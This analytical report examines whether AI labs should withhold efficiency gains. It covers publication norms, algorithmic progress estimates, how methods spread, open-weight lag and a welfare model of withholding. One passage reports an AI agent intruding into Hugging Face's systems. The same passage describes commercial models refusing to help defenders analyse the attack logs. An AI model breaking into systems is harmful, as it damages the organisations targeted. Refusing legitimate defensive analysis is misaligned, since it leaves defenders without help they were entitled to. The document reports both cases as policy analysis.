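Conferences had more leverage, because AI researchers need their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, but authors could comply by writing that they foresaw no consequences for society. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, 2022) reports that a year later the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, in which it asked authors to document potential consequences. Even rejecting every dangerous paper would not have kept the methods secret, because researchers often post their papers online when they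 submit them. Breit's committee succeeded in 1940 because journals were then the main way for physicists to reach one another.

Shevlane concludes that the existing system of scientific publication is a poor basis for rules about risk, because it encourages researchers to publish small advances gradually and spreads those advances across hundreds of organisations that nobody controls.

### MIRI's policy of keeping results private

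MIRI had already tried a much stricter policy on its own. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would share a result outside MIRI only after an explicit decision to release it, usually because they expected the release to improve safety.

MIRI was trying to understand how to build powerful AI that would reliably do what people intended. Soares thought this research might also show others how to build more capable AI, just as probability theory had eventually helped people build systems that recognise images. Nobody could tell in advance which ideas would have this effect, but under the new policy, MIRI's researchers didn't have to decide whether an idea was dangerous before discussing it with each other. Soares reported that they already thought more freely at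 closed retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. He also noted that writing papers took time, and he doubted that many outsiders would benefit from half-finished ideas.

The policy spared MIRI from having to prove that a particular result was dangerous enough to withhold, as OpenAI had to with GPT-2. But Soares expected it to make it harder for MIRI to recruit staff, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support. He also accepted that someone else might find the same things in the meantime, which would waste effort.

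MIRI's nondisclosure policy applied only to its own staff. Clark, then at OpenAI, told Axios that the policy was useful partly because others could see what happened (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). Observers learned little, because outsiders can't judge whether unpublished ideas would have been dangerous. In late 2020 MIRI said that the research behind the policy had made less progress than it had hoped. By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it had turned to policy and public outreach, which depend on sharing its views. MIRI had no product to protect, so its motive is easier to believe than a company's. But a small non-profit that withholds its own ideas has almost no effect on what large companies publish.

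### How frontier labs stopped publishing their methods

In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, but let people use the model only through the company's own servers. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that GPT-3's release probably helped others build similar models, partly by revealing how it worked. They also think that a 2022 DeepMind paper on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

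In March 2023 OpenAI reversed its approach to GPT-2 by selling access to its new model, GPT-4, while keeping the method secret. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size and design, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety, although he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

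Other laboratories were also moving toward publishing less. Wasil and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. The same year, Anthropic said it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

By 2025 Google DeepMind was also delaying papers for commercial reasons. In April of that year, the *Financial Times* interviewed current and former staff and reported that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One researcher said they could not imagine it publishing Google's 2017 transformer paper today. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind was reluctant to publish research that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals.

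Critics had made a similar complaint in 2020, when Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics there, to hold back a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its standards, but many outsiders suspected the company wanted to avoid criticism. Gebru then left Google, which said she had resigned, though she said she was fired. A company that can stop its researchers from publishing dangerous work can use the same power to suppress papers that embarrass it.

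Companies have become less open by at least one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose about their data, compute and models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies, so the true decline may be smaller, and the index does not count published papers. They found that companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute, the same kinds of details OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report.

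OpenAI and Anthropic took a step towards openness in 2026 by publishing pretraining figures, which show how fast they are advancing but not how a competitor could catch up.

### Was it safety or competition?

A laboratory's behaviour while it withholds work can help reveal its motive. OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 to outside researchers under a non-commercial agreement and released it publicly within nine months, so its stated concern about misuse is believable even if it also enjoyed the publicity. DeepMind's six-month delay looks commercial, because the reported concern was competitors and the delay would end whether or not anyone had made the method safer. OpenAI gave both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and its chief scientist ranked competition first.

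Anthropic's policy is the hardest to judge, because keeping training methods secret would both slow AI progress and help the company stay ahead. A company's sincerity would be clearer if it also refused to use the efficient methods it withheld, but outsiders would rarely hear about such a decision.

In the debate over open-weight models, safety arguments can also serve commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026 that both companies were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a developer cannot revoke access or update the safeguards once people have downloaded a model. He is right, but tighter rules on open-weight models would also hurt Anthropic's competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of these models could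 become regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to protect themselves.

### Why Chinese companies still publish

Several Chinese companies have published the kind of result they would have to withhold under a norm against publishing efficiency gains. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the trained parameters of its V3 model with a detailed technical report on how to train a very large model while using only a small part of it for each word, and how to do much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. Both methods save compute. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. It published its R1 reasoning model in a similar way a month later. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also released strong open-weight models with technical reports.

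DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company published its research in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought that secrecy gave a company only a temporary advantage when technology was changing quickly, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw the experience of DeepSeek's staff as its real advantage, and said publishing helped attract talented people because engineers were proud when others used their work. Merton described a similar reward system in science, in which researchers share their findings in return for recognition.

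Companies can also profit from publishing. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when customers run its free models, much as Google hoped to profit from copies of GPT-2. Companies with less famous models can win users by giving the models away. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that helped to build Grover, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models so that researchers can study how the models work.

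These reasons could weaken as the companies grow. In September 2025 Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while continuing to release smaller ones. A market leader has more to lose by publishing than a company trying to catch up, and OpenAI became more secretive as its products became more valuable.

In 2026 American officials also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's, according to Axios. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet set detailed safety standards for either. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But restricting use of the models would not remove the technical reports,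 so developers anywhere could still read how to train a model more cheaply.

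## Would less publishing slow the spread of AI efficiency gains?

Less publishing would probably delay the spread of efficiency gains by some months but would not slow outsiders' progress after that. A rich AI company can get an unpublished method by hiring someone who knows it, stealing it or rediscovering it. Universities and small companies depend more on papers, so a norm against publishing would hold them back for longer. The value of a delay depends on how fast methods improve, and the highest estimates of that rate are about 20 times the lowest.

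### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers measure efficiency gains by comparing the compute that older and newer methods need to reach the same score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

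How fast AI efficiency appears to improve depends on the score that systems are asked to reach. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) points out that an easy score makes progress look slow, because an old method can reach it with modest extra compute. To match the best recent systems, an old method might need an impossible amount. Progress in language models is also hard to measure because they soon get nearly every question on a test right, so no single test stays useful for many years.

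In December 2025, Epoch AI combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to put the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale. A model should score 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch's researchers then assumed that C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods.

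They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation alone implies a fourfold gain each year, and the third implies twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Sixfold is a reasonable but rough central guess. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for published estimates. The low end is close to the 2.8 times a year implied by the eight-month halving that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023.

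Accounts from inside the laboratories also suggest fast progress. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were ahead of all competing models. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish was arguing for regulation to start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules. That makes his claim easier to believe than most that companies make about themselves, although Anthropic has obvious reasons to make it.

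Progress may be speeding up as well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become a 36-fold one.

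Secrecy is meant to slow the spread of methods, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to work out how well it does so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### What is a delay worth?

Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. A year later, the laboratory can train an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who gets every method L years late needs 6^L times as much compute as the leader to train an equally capable model at the same time, or about 2.4 times as much for a six-month delay and six times as much for a one-year delay.

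| Yearly gain | Compute to repeat a 10^26 run a year later | Extra compute needed if six months late | Extra compute needed if a year late | Time for compute needs to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 times | 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 times | 6 times | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7.7 times | 60 times | 7 months |

The outsider in this example improves just as fast as the leader. If it is always six months behind, it will have the leader's July 2027 methods in January 2028. A year later it will have the leader's July 2028 methods, which are six times better. A constant lag therefore delays each of the outsider's advances but doesn't change its rate of progress. The outsider would improve more slowly only if the lag kept growing. If the lag grew by a month every year, the outsider would improve by a factor of 6^(11/12), or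 5.2, each year instead of six.

Faster progress leaves the length of the delay unchanged but makes it more expensive to overcome. If efficiency triples each year, an outsider six months behind can match the leader by using 1.7 times as much compute, which a rich competitor could probably afford. If efficiency grows sixtyfold each year, the outsider would need 7.7 times as much, which hardly anyone could buy.

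A delay also matters more to people with small budgets when progress is fast. An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute and immediate access to the leader's methods could match the leader's current model in 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in 7 months if it improves sixtyfold. Adding a six-month lag lengthens the first wait by about a quarter and nearly doubles the second.

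These waits matter to anyone who hopes to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic's figures were a problem for a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because someone would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If a leading model takes less than 10^26 operations to train, clusters too small to be monitored may soon be big enough to train one. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said only "most" of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. That correction is fair, but it changes the timing only a little. If the operations needed fall sixfold a year, a model that took 10^27 operations would take about 10^26 after 15 months.

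These calculations all assume that outsiders invent nothing themselves. If outsiders found half of each year's gain (on a logarithmic scale) on their own and got the rest a year late, they would need 2.4 times the leader's compute instead of six times.

The calculations also assume that the leader learns nothing from others. Suppose two equally good laboratories each discover half of the year's sixfold gain. If each learns the other's methods after a fixed delay, both still improve sixfold a year in the long run. If neither ever learns them, each improves only 2.4-fold. Permanent secrecy could therefore slow the leaders themselves, which would be a much larger benefit than delaying outsiders. But this would require that the secrets never leak and that neither laboratory rediscovers the other's methods.

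### Who could rediscover a withheld method?

Some methods help mainly in large training runs, so a small group might never notice that they work. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks of different designs. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch to early transformers had cut compute by a factor of about 350.

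They attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could account for (again on a logarithmic scale) to this switch and to DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers should train on more data for a given size of model. Total gains were about 3,400-fold at the scale of 2023's models but less than 100-fold in very small training runs. The large figures are less certain than the general pattern, because they are extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters and a small error in the measured trend would change them a lot.

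A university group that tried such a method on a small model might see little benefit and drop it. Even if the group heard that the method worked, it would gain less than a frontier lab. Other large companies have the most to gain, and they also have enough compute to find the method themselves.

For methods like these, knowing which ideas work at scale may be a more valuable secret than the ideas themselves. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that, according to people in the industry, many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. If a laboratory tests 20 published ideas in large runs and one of them works, a competitor that learns which one can skip the other 19 runs. A technical report on a successful model reveals this even if it contains no new ideas, so a norm that covered only new methods would not cover it.

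When gains grow with scale, the leaders' yearly rate also overstates what a small developer gets from a leaked method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain how a company might measure its progress. The company trains this year's model with 3 × 10^25 operations and calculates that last year's methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of 3.3 times. If it tried the new methods at last year's smaller scale of 10^25 operations, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. A developer with a small budget should expect a gain closer to this lower figure.

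Other methods take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods that developers used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half needed less hardware than the equivalent of a single server with eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10^21 operations, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could do that many operations in about four days.

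A quarter of the methods took almost no computation to check because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so the results had to be identical. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on eight-chip machines that were modest by 2025 standards. The transformer, the most important of Gundlach's scale-dependent methods, therefore began as a small experiment, although Google had plenty of chips to test it at larger scales.

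Thousands of groups could repeat experiments of this size, and nobody could supervise them all. Scher calls clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. In the simple rediscovery model, doubling the number of groups that might find a secret halves the expected time until one of them does.

Barnett's figures probably make rediscovery look easier than it is, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work from closed laboratories. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical new method was also roughly doubling every year. If that continued until 2028, the median method would take about 1,000 H100s to develop, which few universities have.

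The two studies are compatible. Barnett measured how much compute it takes to produce an idea, and Gundlach and colleagues showed why it can take far more compute to discover that the idea is important. Small groups can produce ideas, but to discover which ones are important they need either a large cluster or a hint from someone who has one.

The model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a shortage of compute slows research. In the model, progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips available for experiments. A company with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of its experimental compute would make progress at 35 per cent of the leader's speed. If the leader improved sixfold a year, this company would still improve 1.9-fold without reading anyone's papers.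 The exponents are assumptions, but the lag calculation assumed that such a company would make no progress on its own, which is unlikely.

### How methods spread

Papers have helped spread efficiency gains. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. The list includes only published methods, so it can't show how much DeepSeek learned in other ways. A norm against publishing such methods would stop them from spreading through papers if every laboratory followed it, but DeepSeek and other companies still publish. When frontier labs withhold their methods, they therefore protect only those that no publishing company has found.

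Releasing a model's weights reveals part of how the developer made it. Running the model requires knowing the network's design, so others can copy any gains that come from that design. The weights don't show how the developer chose the data or ran the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the finished model without having to train it, which is more useful to someone who wants to misuse a capability than any paper about efficient training.

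Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, and a norm about papers would not affect that. Tom Brown, who measured efficiency gains with Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2020, left and helped to found Anthropic. An employer can forbid people to take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they will still remember which approaches failed. Many AI companies are based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. There are no good public figures on how much knowledge spreads this way, but it could easily be the fastest route between two companies in the same city.

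Distillation copies skills more than methods. A model trained on another's outputs learns to give similar answers for much less than the original cost, but its developer still doesn't know how the original company built its model. A distilled model can look very efficient even though it relies on compute that another company used, so Epoch AI left such models out of its estimate. A company can try to prevent distillation by blocking suspicious customers or hiding its model's reasoning, but publishing fewer papers makes no difference.

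Theft is harder to measure because successful thefts can go undetected. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A training method might be only a few pages of text or code. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. If laboratories publish less, they will have more secrets worth stealing, so without better security, a norm against publishing could just mean that methods spread through theft instead.

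### How long did o1's method stay secret?

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest recent case of a valuable method that its inventor did not publish. The preview, released on 12 September 2024, wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering and did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and published graphs showing that scores rose with more of this training and more time spent reasoning. It kept the training details secret. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead.

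Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. At the usual rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold gain takes about 15 months.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with the weights and a paper explaining the method. It had trained its V3 model on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding correct answers. On a difficult American school mathematics contest, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 per cent for R1 and 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the proprietary frontier at its release, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1's preview and R1.

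DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 probably included text written by other companies' models. OpenAI had hidden the raw reasoning, which limited what could be copied. Within days of R1's release, Moonshot AI described a similar approach in a report on its Kimi k1.5 model. That two companies developed it at about the same time suggests that any strong laboratory could have done so once it knew the idea was worth trying.

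OpenAI's graphs showed other labs that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked at scale, so it was worth trying. The graphs contained no recipe, but finding out that the method works is the expensive part. To protect such a method for longer, a company would have to keep quiet about why its product was good, and perhaps delay the product, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to do neither.

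Test scores may also exaggerate how completely DeepSeek caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open models of 2026 for it. That is surely too strong, but a model can match another on mathematics problems and still be less useful.

Within a week of DeepSeek's publication, a group at Berkeley reported that it had reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30 of compute. DeepSeek, a well-equipped company, had taken four months to match o1, whose method was unpublished. The Berkeley group had reproduced only a toy version, nowhere near a competitor to o1, but the paper let students experiment with the idea and improve it.

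### How far behind are the open models now?

By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind proprietary models. He measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by 29 days because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

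Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models looks wider in some of the areas that worry people most. Barry compared models on cybersecurity tests in October 2026 and found open-weight models six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute had put the same gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a visual reasoning test that used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind,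 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The LessWrong analysis *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests underestimate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a measured lag of three or four months is really six to eight. The analysis also warned that private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and that poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are. All these measures count from release, but a frontier lab may have had its model for months before then.

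The measured gap doesn't directly show how late methods reach open developers, because they may also have less compute and worse data. If better methods were the leaders' only source of progress, and made training sixfold more efficient each year, an outsider with half the compute would be 4.6 months behind even if it learned every method on the day of its discovery. The leaders also add compute each year, so the actual lag would be shorter. Still, a shortage of chips probably explains part of the measured gap, so secrecy can account for less of it.

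Raschka's figures also allow a crude test of whether secrecy has worked so far. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind, and two Kimi models in 2026 were 95 and 64 days behind. American frontier labs had mostly stopped publishing their core methods before any of these models came out. The best open developers have still stayed within a few months of them, and these four figures don't show the gap growing steadily. The gap might have been shorter if the labs had published everything, but only by a few months at most.

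### What could a publication norm add?

A norm against publishing can delay a large competitor only until it gets the method some other way. Suppose hiring, distillation and rediscovery together bring a method to every large company within four months, as roughly happened with o1. Even perfect compliance with the norm would then delay competitors by at most four months compared with immediate publication. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, they would need 1.8 times as much compute in the meantime.

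A norm against publishing could do more to keep methods from people who have no other way to get them. A university group or small company usually can't hire a frontier researcher or pay for large experiments, so it may wait until somebody publishes. The Berkeley students, for example, needed DeepSeek's paper. But these groups also have the least compute to use a method dangerously, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

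A norm against publishing efficiency gains would change little at the frontier labs, because commercial secrecy already keeps most of their methods out of papers. The developers who publish today, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and university laboratories, would have to adopt it. It would have to cover technical reports and open weights as well as papers that introduce new ideas. If even one strong developer refused, everyone else could read about the method a few months late. Even if they all agreed, gains could still spread through staff moves, distillation, theft and rediscovery.

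## When does withholding a result do more harm than good?

Withholding a result does more harm than good when it delays the people who would prevent damage longer than it delays those who would cause it, or when nobody uses the extra time. Secrecy about AI efficiency gains does little direct harm to defenders, since a hospital or a power company can't protect itself with a training method. It does more harm to researchers with small budgets and to everyone who would benefit from cheaper AI. A delay of a few months could still be worth that harm, but only if someone has a plan for using the time.

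### Who gains from a published result?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain when publishing a result makes misuse more or less harmful. A paper helps attackers only if they have the skill to apply the knowledge and would not have got it some other way, so it most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the result but could not have discovered it. The same holds for defenders, but they also need a defence that works and a way to spread it without too much expense or effort.

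Security flaws in software usually meet those conditions because vendors can patch them. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Publishing nuclear engineering research gives defenders almost nothing. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help its neighbors build better bunkers.

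AI misuse is often hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising one another by voice. Detection software helps, but attackers can adapt to it. When the developers of the fake news model Grover discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

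They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for anyone designing a norm, since otherwise each of fifty groups could justify publishing by citing the other forty-nine. It is less persuasive to a university group that already knows DeepSeek won't withhold its results.

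### What an efficiency gain gives each side

Large AI companies usually get a training method within months even if it isn't published, and a lone criminal has no cluster to run it on. Publication therefore makes the most difference to developers with plenty of chips but less research talent than a frontier lab, such as a second-tier company or a government with a modest AI programme. Most of them want to make useful products, so publication probably raises the risk of carelessness more than the risk of attack.

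Publishing a capability advance gives defenders nothing to patch, but it may warn them. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a new method halves the compute a given model needs, some equally capable models now escape the law, and regulators should know that. They need to know how much compute the method saves, not how it works. But disclosing even that much lets rivals know there is something to find, as OpenAI did when it published its graphs for o1.

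Training methods that use less compute also help safety researchers. A university group with 10^22 operations available can train ten models of 10^21 operations each to test whether a safeguard survives further training. With a method that halves the compute needed per model, it can train twenty. The same method helps people who only want more capable models. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that extra openness would speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway. That seems right for safety techniques but less so for training methods, which safety researchers often have to learn from other people's papers. Still, much safety research is done on finished models, and better access to those would often help more than more efficient training.

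Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits unrelated to security, and accept that these could outweigh a security loss. These benefits are large for a general training method, because cheaper models help with almost everything people use AI for. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

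### A model of who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a welfare model that puts some of these factors into equations. In the model, a laboratory has finished an AI system with both harmful and protective uses. It can keep the system on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with hardly any restrictions.

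Three groups would use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal or copy a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model. Opportunists misuse it only if doing so is easy. Defenders are scattered across many organisations and often lack the adversaries' other ways of getting a substitute. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, at constant rates λS and λD, so their average waits are 1/λS and 1/λD.

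If adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model at a constant rate λS and defenders at a constant rate λD, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so releasing the model then adds q × e^(−λt) to what the group can do, where q is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's baseline, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders 1.43. After one year, there is a 39 per cent chance that adversaries still lack one and a 50 per cent chance that defenders do, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. With annual rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release at one year would help adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders.

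The laboratory may still be right to withhold the model when adversaries are quicker. Opportunists have almost no other way to get it, so a release gives them nearly its full value, and nobody can recall the weights. Commey subtracts these harms from the benefits of access and finds the best policy under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, keeping control in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8 per cent.

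Commey chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Widening the input ranges raised the share of cases that favoured keeping control from 18.3 to 32.3 per cent, and narrowing them cut it to 7.7 per cent. The assumed benefits of release mattered more than the adversaries' speed. The share was 31.5 per cent when those benefits were in the lowest quarter of their range and 6.5 per cent when they were in the highest. For the adversaries' speed, the corresponding figures were 25.3 and 12.9 per cent. The model can't settle whether to release any particular system, but it shows what someone would have to measure first.

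Commey also describes a real case in which restrictions delayed a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so the attacker had fewer restrictions than the defender. One incident can't show how often restrictions delay defenders.

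### From releasing models to publishing methods

Commey's central question is how long each group would wait if the result stayed secret. That question applies equally to training methods, as does the warning that nobody can undo a release. But Commey's model assumes that the laboratory's decision about its training code and data stays the same, and several of its other conclusions do not apply to training methods.

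Opportunists can't use a paper on efficient training until somebody trains a model with it and releases the weights. They are the strongest reason against releasing a model, but they hardly matter at first when the decision is whether to publish a paper. Most defenders have little use for the paper either, since people who maintain software want a model that finds flaws, not instructions for training one. The main early users are therefore other AI developers, and how careful they are matters more than whether they count as attackers or defenders.

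Training methods also differ from models in that they can't be built to refuse dangerous requests. Training a model to refuse such requests before releasing it was the policy that most often came out best in Commey's calculations. The developer of a training method can keep it private, share it with a selected group or publish it.

### Does secrecy concentrate power?

Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that withholding research could give a few wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, went further in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He expected people to get most of their information through AI systems, and he considered the dangers of proprietary systems considerably greater than any catastrophe from the misuse of open ones.

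Bostrom agrees that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But if everyone has the same algorithms, the developers with the most compute and data have an advantage, so publication shifts power towards people who are already rich. Bostrom also sees some benefit in having fewer powerful developers, because they could coordinate more easily.

Concentrated power is a more serious worry with a publication norm than with today's secrecy, because a norm would mainly bind the companies and universities that still publish, and these are also the ones challenging the leaders. Whittlestone and Ovadya think a legitimate process for deciding what to withhold could reduce the danger. Such a process would make arbitrary decisions less likely, but the leaders would still benefit from a fair decision to withhold a rival's paper.

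### Outside checks, small budgets and suspicious motives

Secrecy also makes it harder to check what companies say about safety. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a weak model soon disappoints its users, whereas an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. Outsiders can correct that optimism, and they don't always need the training method to do it. Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques and plans even where code stays private. But safety information can be hard to separate from commercially sensitive information. Anthropic, for example, cut evidence from METR's public report because it might help competitors. An evaluator with private access is better than no check, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

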